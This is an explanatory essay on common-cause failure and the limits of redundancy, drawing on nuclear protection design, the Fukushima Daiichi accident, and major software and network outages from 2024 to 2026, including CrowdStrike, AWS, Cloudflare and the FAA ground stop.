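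The two systems differ in design and equipment, and the secondary system has no software, so they cannot share a programming mistake. This makes the argument for their independence much stronger than it would be for two programs written by separate teams. But both systems protect the same reactor on the same site, and both depend on engineers having correctly worked out which conditions are dangerous.

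Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, assessed the two systems separately and found that each met its target. The common-mode failure rates assigned to the systems limited the reliability Daly and Orme could claim, and the calculated rates of random failure mattered less. The beta-factor model would predict this with four guardlines.

If a primary and a secondary system each fail on 1 demand in 10,000, and the secondary fails in just 1% of the cases where the primary has failed, a joint failure is 100 times as likely as it would be if the systems were independent. No practical test could detect the difference, but the secondary is very valuable either way.

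British regulators have continued to favor this arrangement. More recently, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed a new reactor design whose developer had found significant shortfalls in the production quality of its computer platform and had planned work to address them. ONR accepted that a hardware-based secondary protection system gave adequate diversity between layers.

### The case against more diversity

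A second system costs money throughout the plant's life, because it needs its own spare parts, tests and trained staff. The expense can also delay improvements. Digital equipment is generally more reliable than the aging analog equipment it replaces, but Shorthill and colleagues say technical challenges and costs have slowed its adoption at nuclear plants. If a plant keeps its old protection system because it can't afford both a new one and a backup, the diversity rule may have made the plant less safe.

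Adding equipment also adds ways to fail. The first space shuttle had four computers running identical software and a fifth running a separately written backup. In April 1981 NASA called off the first launch because the backup could not synchronize with the other four. John Garman, a NASA software manager, later traced the problem to a small timing error in the primary software that had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up. The error became serious only because two different systems had to agree on the time. The shuttle flew two days after the canceled launch.

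A protection system can also act when it shouldn't. If either of two systems can shut down a reactor, and each does so by mistake once in ten years, the plant will have a false shutdown about every five years. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false shutdowns, but then the failure of either system can block a necessary one. The NRC's guide describes a worse case, in which a software fault starts only part of the emergency cooling but indicates to the operators that all of it is running. They may take longer to understand and correct this than if nothing had started.

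It is also hard to show that two systems are different enough. Two manufacturers may use the same chip or compiler without knowing it. The NRC has a 2010 method for scoring diversity, but its guide warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that the score should not be the only justification for a design. The IAEA reports that countries have different criteria for diverse backups and haven't agreed on how much diversity is enough.

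Defenders of diversity have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. A backup can be much simpler than the system it protects. The NRC's examples of alternative defenses include a watchdog timer, which puts equipment into a safe state if the main computer stops responding. Engineers can check such a simple device far more thoroughly than a computer. Operators also usually notice a false start, because the equipment visibly begins to run, while an inability to start may stay hidden until an accident. Bishop describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, to be used more heavily where the uncertainty or the possible harm is greater. On that view, a diverse backup makes sense for a reactor's shutdown system but would be wasteful for its air conditioning.

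### Estimating software failures without a record

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and several universities are trying to produce the software estimates that the NRC doesn't yet trust. Too few software common-cause failures have been recorded to calculate a beta factor in the usual way. Shorthill and colleagues therefore adapted the scoring table and raised its upper limit from 0.3 to 0.999, because when a program fails, its identical copies may nearly always fail too.

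Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, extended the method to systems whose programs differ. For each group of components that share something, they calculate

Q(shared failure) = φ × Q(common)

Q(common) is the theoretical probability of a joint failure, given what the components share, such as software requirements. The researchers estimate it partly from the chance of human error during software development. The defense factor φ ranges from 0.001 to 0.999, and a low value means that testing, training, access controls and other outside measures defend the group well.

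They also replaced the category for physical separation with one for similarity of inputs, because moving a computer to another room doesn't change what its program does with a number. If all the programs in a group read the same inputs, that category alone puts φ at 0.32 or more. Even with perfect grades in every other category, about a third of the theoretical probability remains.

Bao and colleagues applied this method to two versions of a reactor shutdown system with four divisions. One version uses the same software throughout, and the other uses two programs that each run in two divisions. A processor in the second version belongs to several groups, since it shares a program with one neighbor and requirements with all of them. This is more realistic than assuming that different programs have nothing in common. But the researchers describe their analyses as demonstrations based on limited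 design information and test data, and the weights are still expert judgments. They also concede that diversity adds complexity and may miss some sources of failure, and that finding the best mix of diversity and redundancy is still difficult. For now, their method is more useful for comparing two designs than for stating how often either will fail.

### Three social scientists on redundancy

Most engineers who object to diversity rules think redundancy works and argue about how much to buy. Three social scientists have questioned redundancy more deeply.

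Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. He attributed this to two properties: the parts of such a system interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. He called the second property tight coupling, which is different from a coupling factor. Safety devices are parts too, so each one adds interactions. If Perrow is right, a regulator who responds to every accident by adding another safeguard may help cause the next one. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers had added zirconium plates at a late stage for extra safety. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

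Perrow's argument is hard to test because it includes no measure of complexity. It also doesn't show that an added safeguard creates more risk than it removes. The Fermi plates did harm, but one would have to weigh that harm against the benefits of all the added devices that have worked without attracting notice.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave more specific reasons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra safeguards can create hidden common-cause failures. They can also make people less careful, because each person expects someone else to catch mistakes. And they can encourage managers to run a system harder because it seems safer.

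Adding guards at a nuclear site can raise the risk of insider help for thieves. Suppose that 1 guard in 1,000 would help thieves steal nuclear material, and that one corrupt guard is enough. A site with 5 guards then has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, and a site with 20 has about a 2% chance. Since more guards also protect better against outside attackers, whether the site should hire them depends on which danger is greater.

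Sagan found a Cold War example of a backup that could have caused a false warning of attack. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, commanders in the United States would have lost the radar and the bomber together and seen signs of a nuclear blast, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

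Sagan concludes that planners should ask what side effects each added safeguard might have, not that redundancy is useless. ARP4761's analyses can catch physical side effects, but they are much less likely to reveal that an inspector skims a report because two colleagues will read it later.

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, raises the most serious objection for anyone who certifies a system. In *When Failure Is an Option* (2009) and later work, he argues that engineers use redundancy to claim levels of reliability that they could never test directly. They test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities, but this is valid only if the parts fail independently, and they can't test that either.

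Suppose that two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and an engineer claims that both will fail together no more than once in 10 billion hours. Confirming the claim with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion hours of testing without a joint failure. The engineer could instead test for independence by checking the second unit each time the first fails. That would take about as long, because it requires about 300,000 failures of the first unit, at 100,000 hours each.

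Switching the first unit off 300,000 times would be much quicker, but it would only show that the second unit can take over from a healthy one. It would not reproduce whatever makes the first unit fail in service, which might also affect the second. In January 2008, ice that had built up in the fuel pipes of a British Airways Boeing 777 broke loose and starved both engines of fuel just short of the runway at Heathrow, though everyone survived. The engines had passed their certification tests, but investigators found that the tests had not covered this danger because nobody had known about it.

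Engineers therefore have to judge independence from their understanding of how things fail, and Downer argues that this understanding may be incomplete in ways nobody can see. The 1993 nuclear policy avoids part of the problem by assuming that the software has failed in every channel. But someone must still judge that the backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### What aviation's safety record shows

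The obvious reply to the critics is that airliners hardly ever crash. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident in 37.7 million flights in 2023 and seven in 40.6 million in 2024. Airliners are full of duplicated systems that nobody has proved independent by testing. If complexity and hidden dependence were as dangerous as the critics suggest, we would expect many more accidents. Duplicate engines, hydraulic systems and flight computers have each failed together at some time, but very rarely, and several of those aircraft still landed.

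This is strong evidence against the idea that redundancy generally does more harm than good, but weaker evidence that engineers can calculate the risk of a new design in advance. Before an aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer has to claim that a particular kind of failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To confirm that at 95% confidence, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need to fly for about 1,000 years without such a failure.

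Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable but offers a different explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them in enormous numbers, and every crash is investigated. This experience has exposed many of the hidden dependences, sometimes through fatal accidents, and each new design keeps most of what worked. On this account, common-cause analyses help partly because analysts can consult a long list of past accidents.

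Defenders can fairly answer that the method includes learning from accidents, and that ARP4761 incorporates some of the lessons. But this answer is most convincing for a technology with a long record and few sudden changes. The world's roughly 440 power reactors add only about 440 reactor-years of experience each year, far too little to confirm that a rare type of accident is as unlikely as the calculations suggest.

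## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: one flood, many backups

In November 2010 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, issued a safety review for Unit 1 that put the frequency of core damage at about once in 26 million years. Four months later the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The calculation covered faults that begin inside the plant, and considered one reactor at a time. It left out fires, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis because Japanese rules did not require the owner to include them, according to the second volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

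According to the first volume of *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck about 180 kilometers from the plant at 14:46 on March 11, 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. The other three units were already down for refueling and inspection. The fuel kept producing heat, and nearly all the cooling systems needed electricity to run or to be controlled.

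The plant lost grid power first, when all five outside lines in service that afternoon failed at almost the same moment, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japanese rules required at least two lines. Units 5 and 6 had two, but the same tower carried both, and it fell when a nearby embankment gave way.

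TEPCO had designed the plant to survive a loss of grid power. Each reactor had two diesel generators and Unit 6 had a third, for a total of 13. One was out of service for inspection, and the other 12 started within about three minutes of the earthquake.

The first tsunami wave arrived at about 15:27, and the breakwater held it back. The second came about ten minutes later and reached 14 or 15 meters above sea level. The barriers were designed for 5.5 meters, and the ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 meters above sea level. The water around their buildings was up to 5.5 meters deep. Between 15:37 and 15:41, 11 of the 12 running generators stopped supplying power.

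### Thirteen generators

| Generators | Where they stood | Cooled by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, at Units 1 to 4 | Turbine building basements | Seawater | Flooded (one was already out of service) |
| 2, for Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a shared building | Air | Stayed dry, but their switchgear flooded |
| 2, at Unit 5 | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Stayed dry, but lost their cooling pumps |
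| 2, at Unit 6 | Basement of the reactor building annex | Seawater | Stayed dry, but lost their cooling pumps |
| 1, at Unit 6 | Ground floor of its own building | Air | Kept running |

Seven of the 13 generators stayed dry, but only one of those seven kept supplying power. Four of the dry generators needed seawater for cooling and lost it when the flood disabled their pumps, which stood by the shore 4 meters above sea level. The other two were air-cooled, but their power had to pass through switchgear, the cabinets of circuit breakers that connect a generator to the equipment it feeds. That switchgear was in the flooded basement of the same building.

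The plant did have some diversity. TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s to prepare for severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity, so the most useful difference between the generators came about partly by chance. The IAEA found that the designers had varied cooling methods and floor levels without systematically checking whether one cause could still stop everything. The emergency power supply still formally met the agency's own requirement that it survive any single failure. A beta factor taken from generators' maintenance records would not have revealed the weakness either, because the two engines that stayed dry were in working order.

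### What else the water reached

The flood ruined all the high-voltage switchgear at Units 1 to 5, for both ordinary and emergency supplies, so those reactors could not have used grid power even if it had returned that afternoon. Most of the low-voltage distribution panels were wet too, which left few places to connect a generator truck.

The last reserve was batteries, which powered the instruments and the controls of several cooling systems. TEPCO had sized them for at least eight to ten hours. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the batteries and their panels were in the lowest basement, and the water disabled them within about 15 minutes. Unit 3's were half a floor higher and stayed dry. The operators made them last about two days by switching off equipment they could spare.

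The lights and gauges went out in the control room for Units 1 and 2. The operators did not know the water level in either reactor or which cooling systems were working. Later they got a few gauges working again with car batteries.

Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump at all. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes inside a tank of water and ran back down by gravity, which could have gone on for about ten hours. But the operators had closed a valve just before the wave hit, correctly following a procedure meant to stop the reactor from cooling too fast, and without power they could not reopen it. The system's control logic made matters worse. Designers had arranged for a loss of battery power to signal other valves to close, in case a pipe had broken and radioactive steam was escaping. A feature that protected the containment thus worked against the cooling. (Nobody has established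 the final position of all the valves.)

The safeguards meant for a severe accident depended on the same electricity. Fire engines could pump water into a reactor only after its pressure had dropped, and the relief valves that lower the pressure needed battery power and compressed gas, as did the containment vents. The IAEA describes defense in depth as five levels, from sound design to emergency plans for the public. It concluded that the tsunami defeated the first three through a common-mode failure, and that fourth-level measures, such as venting and injecting water by other routes, were inadequate.

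Fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and hydrogen from the overheated cores exploded in three reactor buildings. One was the Unit 4 building, whose reactor contained no fuel. Hydrogen had leaked into it from Unit 3 through shared systems.

### The generator at Unit 6

The surviving generator, 6B, differed from the others in several ways. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the ruined pumps on the shore. It stood above ground in its own building, on land 3 meters higher than that around Units 1 to 4. Its switchgear also stayed dry, unlike that of the two air-cooled generators that failed.

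Unit 5 had lost all its generators but still had working batteries and a cable link to Unit 6. TEPCO had installed the link roughly a decade earlier so that neighboring reactors could share power. At 08:13 on March 12, about 16 and a half hours after Unit 5's blackout began, operators started supplying it with power from generator 6B. Workers laid temporary cables to more of its equipment the next day, and water began flowing into the reactor early on March 14. Both units reached cold shutdown on March 20.

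It also helped that Units 5 and 6 had been shut down before the earthquake, so their fuel gave off much less heat. Their operators had days to respond, compared with hours at Unit 1. If Unit 5 had been at full power that afternoon, a power supply that took 16 hours to connect might have come too late.

TEPCO had built the same kind of link between Units 1 and 2 and between Units 3 and 4. The flood disabled both units in each pair, so neither could supply the other, and no link connected these four units to Units 5 and 6. The safety calculation had assumed that a reactor could borrow power from its neighbor and that there was a 95% chance of getting the grid back within half an hour. Both assumptions are reasonable if one reactor has trouble on an ordinary day.

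### What TEPCO knew about the waves

TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s for a sea level of about 3.1 meters above the local reference, the height that the 1960 tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis. TEPCO applied it, got 5.7 meters, and raised some pumps by 20 centimeters. An update in 2009 raised the estimate to 6.1 meters.

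Also in 2002, a government earthquake-research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where no large one was on record. The civil engineers' method assumed no such earthquake there. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tested the idea by moving a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north to the Fukushima stretch. They calculated that the flood would reach 15.7 meters on the south side of Units 1 to 4.

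They presented this to two senior nuclear managers, Sakae Muto and Masao Yoshida, in June and July 2008. They mainly discussed building an offshore breakwater, which would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. Muto and Yoshida also heard that it might reflect waves towards nearby communities. They decided to ask the civil engineering society to study the matter and to keep using its existing method in the meantime.

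The geological evidence concerned the Jogan tsunami of 869, which left sand far inland on the plains north of the plant. Researchers estimated in 2001 that tsunamis of that size recurred there every 800 to 1,100 years, and more than 1,100 years had already passed. In late 2008, TEPCO used two draft models of the Jogan earthquake to calculate wave heights and got about 8 to 9 meters. It then looked for tsunami sand along the Fukushima coast, found some in the north of the prefecture but none in the south, and concluded that the models needed more work. That conclusion was scientifically fair, though missing sand is weak evidence that no wave came.

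In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert on a government review panel, asked why TEPCO's earthquake report for the plant did not mention Jogan. The regulator replied that tsunamis belonged in the final report. By December 2010 TEPCO was planning internally to submit that report between 2011 and about 2015. The company gave the regulator its 2008 results four days before the disaster, according to Japan Press Weekly.

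TEPCO argues that the cause was unforeseen. No official body had predicted that several sections of the trench would break together, as they did in 2011, and experts disagreed about the smaller earthquake used to calculate the 15.7-meter figure. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament rejected this defense. It found that the company and its regulators had deliberately put off decisions despite several chances to act, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

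The commission has the better case, because TEPCO had known since 1991 that water in the basements would stop everything, and it did not need to foresee the earthquake to act on that. That year, a corroded pipe in the Unit 1 turbine building leaked seawater at 20 cubic meters an hour, and the water got into a generator room through the door and the cable openings. The IAEA reckons that after such an incident, nobody could put the frequency of flooding in the rooms for generators, batteries and switchgear below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and that such a flood would probably lead to core damage. That makes the risk of core damage from leaking pipes alone about 25,000 times the total risk that TEPCO reported for Unit 1 in 2010.

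A breakwater has to be designed for a particular wave height, and disagreement about that height can delay it for years. Even one ordered in July 2008 would have been unfinished in March 2011. Watertight doors or a second set of switchgear upstairs would have helped against a tsunami of any origin and against flooding from a burst pipe, and would presumably have been much quicker to install. TEPCO's account of the 2008 meetings describes breakwaters and seawalls but no plan to protect the equipment rooms.

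The plant's safeguards also depended on a single method for estimating floods. This standard method determined the height of the pumps, the scope of the flood precautions and the figure that the regulator checked. Its estimate for this coast was too low, so both the design and the regulator's review were wrong.

### Other plants on the same coast

Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant, lies about 12 kilometers to the south and has four reactors. TEPCO estimated that the wave was about 9 meters high there, compared with 13 at Daiichi. The ground at Daini was 12 meters above sea level, but water still ran up around Unit 1 and poured in through air intakes and hatches. The seawater pumps at Daini were indoors, but the waves broke the doors. Nine of the 12 generators failed, and so did seven of the eight seawater systems that removed heat from the reactors.

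All four Daini reactors nevertheless reached cold shutdown without core damage. By luck, one line from the grid had survived the earthquake, and the plant could use it because the flood had left most of the switchgear in the main buildings dry enough to work. The equipment for receiving grid power kept the plant supplied, although Japanese rules treated it as ordinary industrial equipment and put diesel generators in the strictest class for earthquake resistance.

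Two other companies had prepared for waves closer to the ones that hit their plants in 2011, though neither had predicted a magnitude 9 earthquake. The owner of Onagawa, to the north, had estimated a tsunami height of 13.6 meters in 2002 and judged the plant high enough to need no extra measures. The 2011 wave there measured about 13.8 meters. The owner of Tokai No. 2, to the south, raised the walls around its pumps after Ibaraki Prefecture published a higher estimate in 2007, and the wave came in slightly below that estimate.

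### Portable equipment

After Fukushima, some regulators demanded higher sea walls, but regulators also wanted safeguards that were not specific to flooding. In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of all normal and emergency power, whatever the cause. The industry responded with a program called FLEX. A plant first relies on batteries and other installed equipment, then connects portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and finally receives more from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which are supposed to deliver within 24 hours. Each site keeps one more set of the essential portable equipment than it has reactors. It stores the sets in a protected building or spreads them out so that one event should not destroy too many.

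Fukushima had already shown several ways to lose portable equipment along with the fixed equipment. TEPCO had fire engines on the site and improvised with them from the first night:

- **Access.** Debris covered the site, and the wave had carried a large oil tank onto a road beside Unit 1. Workers took about four hours to find the water inlet under the wreckage and connect a fire engine to it.
- **Shared stocks.** Operators at Unit 3 needed batteries to open its relief valves, but colleagues had already collected the site's spares for Units 1 and 2. They took batteries out of workers' cars.
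- **The accident itself.** The explosion at Unit 3 on March 14 wrecked fire engines and hoses that were pumping seawater into the reactor. It took more than four hours to restore the flow.
- **Valves.** The fire engines also depended on the relief valves, which had no power.

FLEX deals with some of this. Plants have installed connection points in more than one place, and the extra set and the distant depots help when several reactors are in trouble together. FLEX does less to help the people who have to do the work in the dark, among debris and perhaps in high radiation. Analysts at Fukushima Daiichi had estimated about a 1 in 500 chance that operators would fail to vent a containment by hand, but at Unit 2 the operators never managed to open the vent. That is a reason to doubt similarly low failure estimates for portable pumps.

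The sharpest dispute in the United States has been over how severe a flood or earthquake the portable equipment must survive. After Fukushima, the NRC had every plant recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards, and at most sites the new estimate for at least one kind of flood exceeded the one used in the original design. Its staff proposed requiring that portable equipment survive hazards of the recalculated size. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two for a final rule that requires protection only against hazards of the size assumed in the original design. The majority preferred to deal with the higher estimates plant by plant. The two dissenters objected that the rule abandoned a central lesson of Fukushima.

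The dissenters were right about shared causes. If a plant uses the same flood estimate for its fixed pumps and for the shed that holds the portable ones, an error in that estimate can put both under water. Plants avoid this problem if they store their equipment on higher ground than the rule requires.

### The hardened core and independent levels

France chose to rely more on fixed equipment. In June 2012 its nuclear regulator required every plant to have a "hardened core", a small set of essential equipment able to withstand earthquakes and floods well beyond what the plant was originally designed for. It includes an extra diesel generator and an emergency water source for each reactor, and a protected crisis center for the site. Électricité de France, which runs the country's reactors, also set up a rapid-response force that can bring pumps and generators to a plant in trouble.

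A hardened generator can start within minutes without anyone dragging cables through mud, so it avoids many of the difficulties that TEPCO's crews faced. But its designers still have to decide how large an earthquake or flood it must survive, and a larger one could disable it along with everything else. Standardization is another coupling factor, because French reactors come in a few standard series and a design mistake in the new generators could affect many plants. It would do harm at several plants together only if they all needed the generators at once. The portable equipment is slower but comes from elsewhere. Having both makes sense because they have different weaknesses. The company missed its original 2018 deadline for the generators, and its schedule for the rest of the work runs into the 2030s.

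Specialists at an IAEA conference in October 2013 concluded that defense in depth was still valid but needed strengthening. They asked for more work on choosing between fixed and mobile equipment, designing a hardened core, and assessing whether the levels of defense are independent. Under the IAEA's revised design requirements, published in 2016, the levels must be as independent as practicable. In particular, equipment for dealing with melted fuel should be as separate as practicable from the ordinary safety systems.

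At Fukushima Daiichi, this requirement would have ruled out relief valves and vents that depended on the same flooded batteries as the cooling systems, but only if someone had judged a separate supply practicable. The requirement leaves that judgment to designers and regulators. It cannot be absolute, because all the levels at a plant share a site and usually a workforce. The IAEA's standards also do not automatically bind its member states, and Japan's own rules before 2011 did not require plants to plan for a long loss of all power.

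## Shared software updates and hosting, 2024 to 2026

TEPCO owned the basements that flooded and could have inspected them at any time. By contrast, a business that runs on networked computers depends on equipment and software belonging to other companies, and may not know which ones. Two hospitals in different countries, with different staff and computers, can run the same security program and receive the same faulty update within minutes.

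Organizations may also share other services. A few cloud providers rent out computers to much of the world, and they group their data centers into regions, so thousands of businesses can depend on one cluster of buildings in Virginia. Before a computer can reach a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the lookup fails, nobody can reach the site, even though its servers are working. Identity services check who is logging in, and traffic filters block attacks before they reach a website. Any of these services can be a coupling factor for unrelated organizations.

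Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, sorts most major cloud incidents into three kinds: a system runs out of a resource, such as database capacity; a network misroutes or loses traffic; or a security system locks out people it should let in. Hochstein considers all three unavoidable. The best-documented failures of 2024 and 2025 include examples of each.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024: one file, 8.5 million computers

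Falcon, a program made by the American company CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where attackers have more trouble disabling it. But a crash there stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. Between versions, it sends out small content files that describe new attack patterns. In July 2024, customers could not delay those files.

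CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the fault to a version released in February. That version added a way to detect attacks on named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 values for a content file to check, but the code that collected the values supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because the tests and the early content files accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never had to read it.

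On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file that did specify the 21st value. An automated validator approved the file because it was also built to expect 21 values. On each computer, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The file and its validator were based on the same wrong specification, much like the separately written reactor programs that shared a mistake in their requirements.

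CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It took about ten days to restore nearly all of the crashed computers.

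Computers belonging to customers who had stayed a version behind crashed too, because staying behind delayed updates to the program but not to its content files. CrowdStrike had treated those files as data, which seemed to need less care than code. A company with data centers on opposite coasts could lose both if Falcon ran in each. Mac and Linux computers kept working, so customers with a backup on a different operating system got some benefit from diversity.

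### Amazon, October 2025: a missing address

On the night of October 19, 2025, other computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) oldest region, in northern Virginia. Many of Amazon's own services depend on that database. Amazon attributed the failure to a fault in the software that keeps the database's DNS entries up to date.

One program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new plan of which addresses to use. Other programs, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. Amazon ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centers, so that losing one would do no harm. They failed together like this:

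1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its plan, which was now very old, over the newer one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor's cleanup deleted that old plan, and with it every address for the database.

The empty entry also left the software in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. This race condition could not have occurred with only one Enactor. Hochstein lists subsystems that engineers add for reliability among the permanent sources of risk, and the three Enactors were such a subsystem.

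The address was restored in under three hours, but the disruption lasted until the next afternoon because other systems had failed in turn. The software that manages Amazon's rental computers must keep renewing a lease on each physical server, and it records the renewals in DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases expired. When it returned, the software tried to renew them all, but so many attempts timed out and rejoined the queue that it made no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and its engineers had to hold back new work and restart machines selectively.

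Some of the damage reached other regions. Customers worldwide of Redshift, an Amazon data-analysis service, could not use a common type of login for about an hour and a half, because a defect in Redshift sent a query about every such login to Virginia. A customer with a backup in Ireland could not have discovered this dependence on Virginia from the locations of Amazon's data centers.

### Cloudflare, November 2025: a filter that blocked its own customers

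Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. One of its filters estimates whether each visitor is a person or an automated program. The filter relies on a file that lists the features to consider, such as details of the visitor's request. Cloudflare replaces this file across its network every few minutes because the automated programs keep changing.

According to Cloudflare's report, engineers changed the permissions on a database on November 18, 2025. The query that built the feature file for Cloudflare's filtering software then returned many entries twice, which doubled the file's size. The software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software stopped with an error, and websites behind it returned error pages.

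The engineers took a long time to find the cause, partly because the errors came and went. Only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine answered the query. Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, coincidentally went down at about the same time, which made an attack look likely. Engineers stopped the updates and restored an old file, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failures began.

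Cloudflare was running two generations of its software. The newer one returned errors. The older one did less damage because it kept working, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, meaning "almost certainly automated", so it turned people away only from sites that blocked visitors with low scores.

### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

A year later, a flood of messages on the FAA's communications network stopped departures across the United States. Air traffic controllers depend on this network, which the contractor L3Harris runs. Airways Magazine's *Explained* lists voice, video, radar, weather and flight data among the things the network carries. Trouble on the network can therefore interrupt both a controller's radar and radio, even though they may look like separate tools.

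NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the fullest account, which FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress on December 1. On October 21, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install new equipment at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor tried again on November 13, but a fault in the main fiber-optic line kept the new router from configuring itself properly. The technician, unaware of the fault, forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line.

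Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) puts the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, or 200 to 250 per second. That load is modest by modern standards but was too much for the FAA's older equipment. The flood disrupted radar feeds and communications at 17 of the 22 centers that handle high-altitude traffic, and at several that handle aircraft near airports. The FAA stopped departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15.

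The organizations involved blame different things. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when one circuit was recently switched from copper to fiber (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Bedford blamed a "bad installation", which ABC News describes as the preliminary root cause (*FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy added a wrong configuration and poor monitoring, and admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, told Burke (*L3Harris Technologies*, 2026) that its device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it.

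Several of these accounts can be true together, since a router can follow its settings exactly and still flood a network. Everyone giving an account also has a stake in which one is accepted. The transport department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, and the government wants $50 billion from Congress to replace old equipment. In its first statement, the FAA attributed the instability to the old network rather than to its modernization program, but the flood began while a contractor was installing a new router for that program.

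For the 17 centers, this was a common-cause failure. One flood of traffic reached them all through one network, and as far as anyone has reported, they did not knock each other out. Bedford called it "a cascading event", which fits what happened at El Dorado, where a bad line led to a bad installation and then to the flood. Investigators found excess traffic coming from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network settled down once L3Harris blocked those two sites. If the overloaded centers had been keeping the flood going among themselves, blocking two remote sites would probably not have stopped it.

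The copper backup line at El Dorado was working, and by Bedford's account the flood began there. If it had failed along with the main line, El Dorado would presumably have dropped off the network, and the country would have lost only one radio site. Engineers needed to ask what else the backup would carry, as well as the usual question of whether it would work when the main line failed.

NPR says the result was a complete shutdown, but the FAA's statement contradicts this. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still follow and speak to aircraft, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The ground stop kept other aircraft from taking off, which left controllers with fewer to handle and would have helped regardless of what had gone wrong with the network. It was also expensive. Airlines and other operators canceled about 12,500 flights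 that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

The FAA then disabled the broadcast function on the routers where the flood had started and on about 60 similar ones. It also paused new installations of Juniper routers, according to Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026). Disabling the broadcast function was a sensible way to reduce the coupling because the FAA could do it before everyone agreed on the root cause.

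### Five outages in one week

The ground stop was one of several failures that week. On Thursday, November 12, Microsoft's email service went down for about a day. For half an hour, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use. On Tuesday a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed, and Apple had trouble as well. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that officials ruled out cyberattacks. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that the FAA saw no sign of a link between its failure and Microsoft's.

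Five failures in a week can happen by chance, although it is natural to think they must have one cause. If outages big enough for the national news happened independently and averaged one a week, five or more would fall in the same calendar week about once every five years. Such a week would be surprising, but most people would have lived through several.

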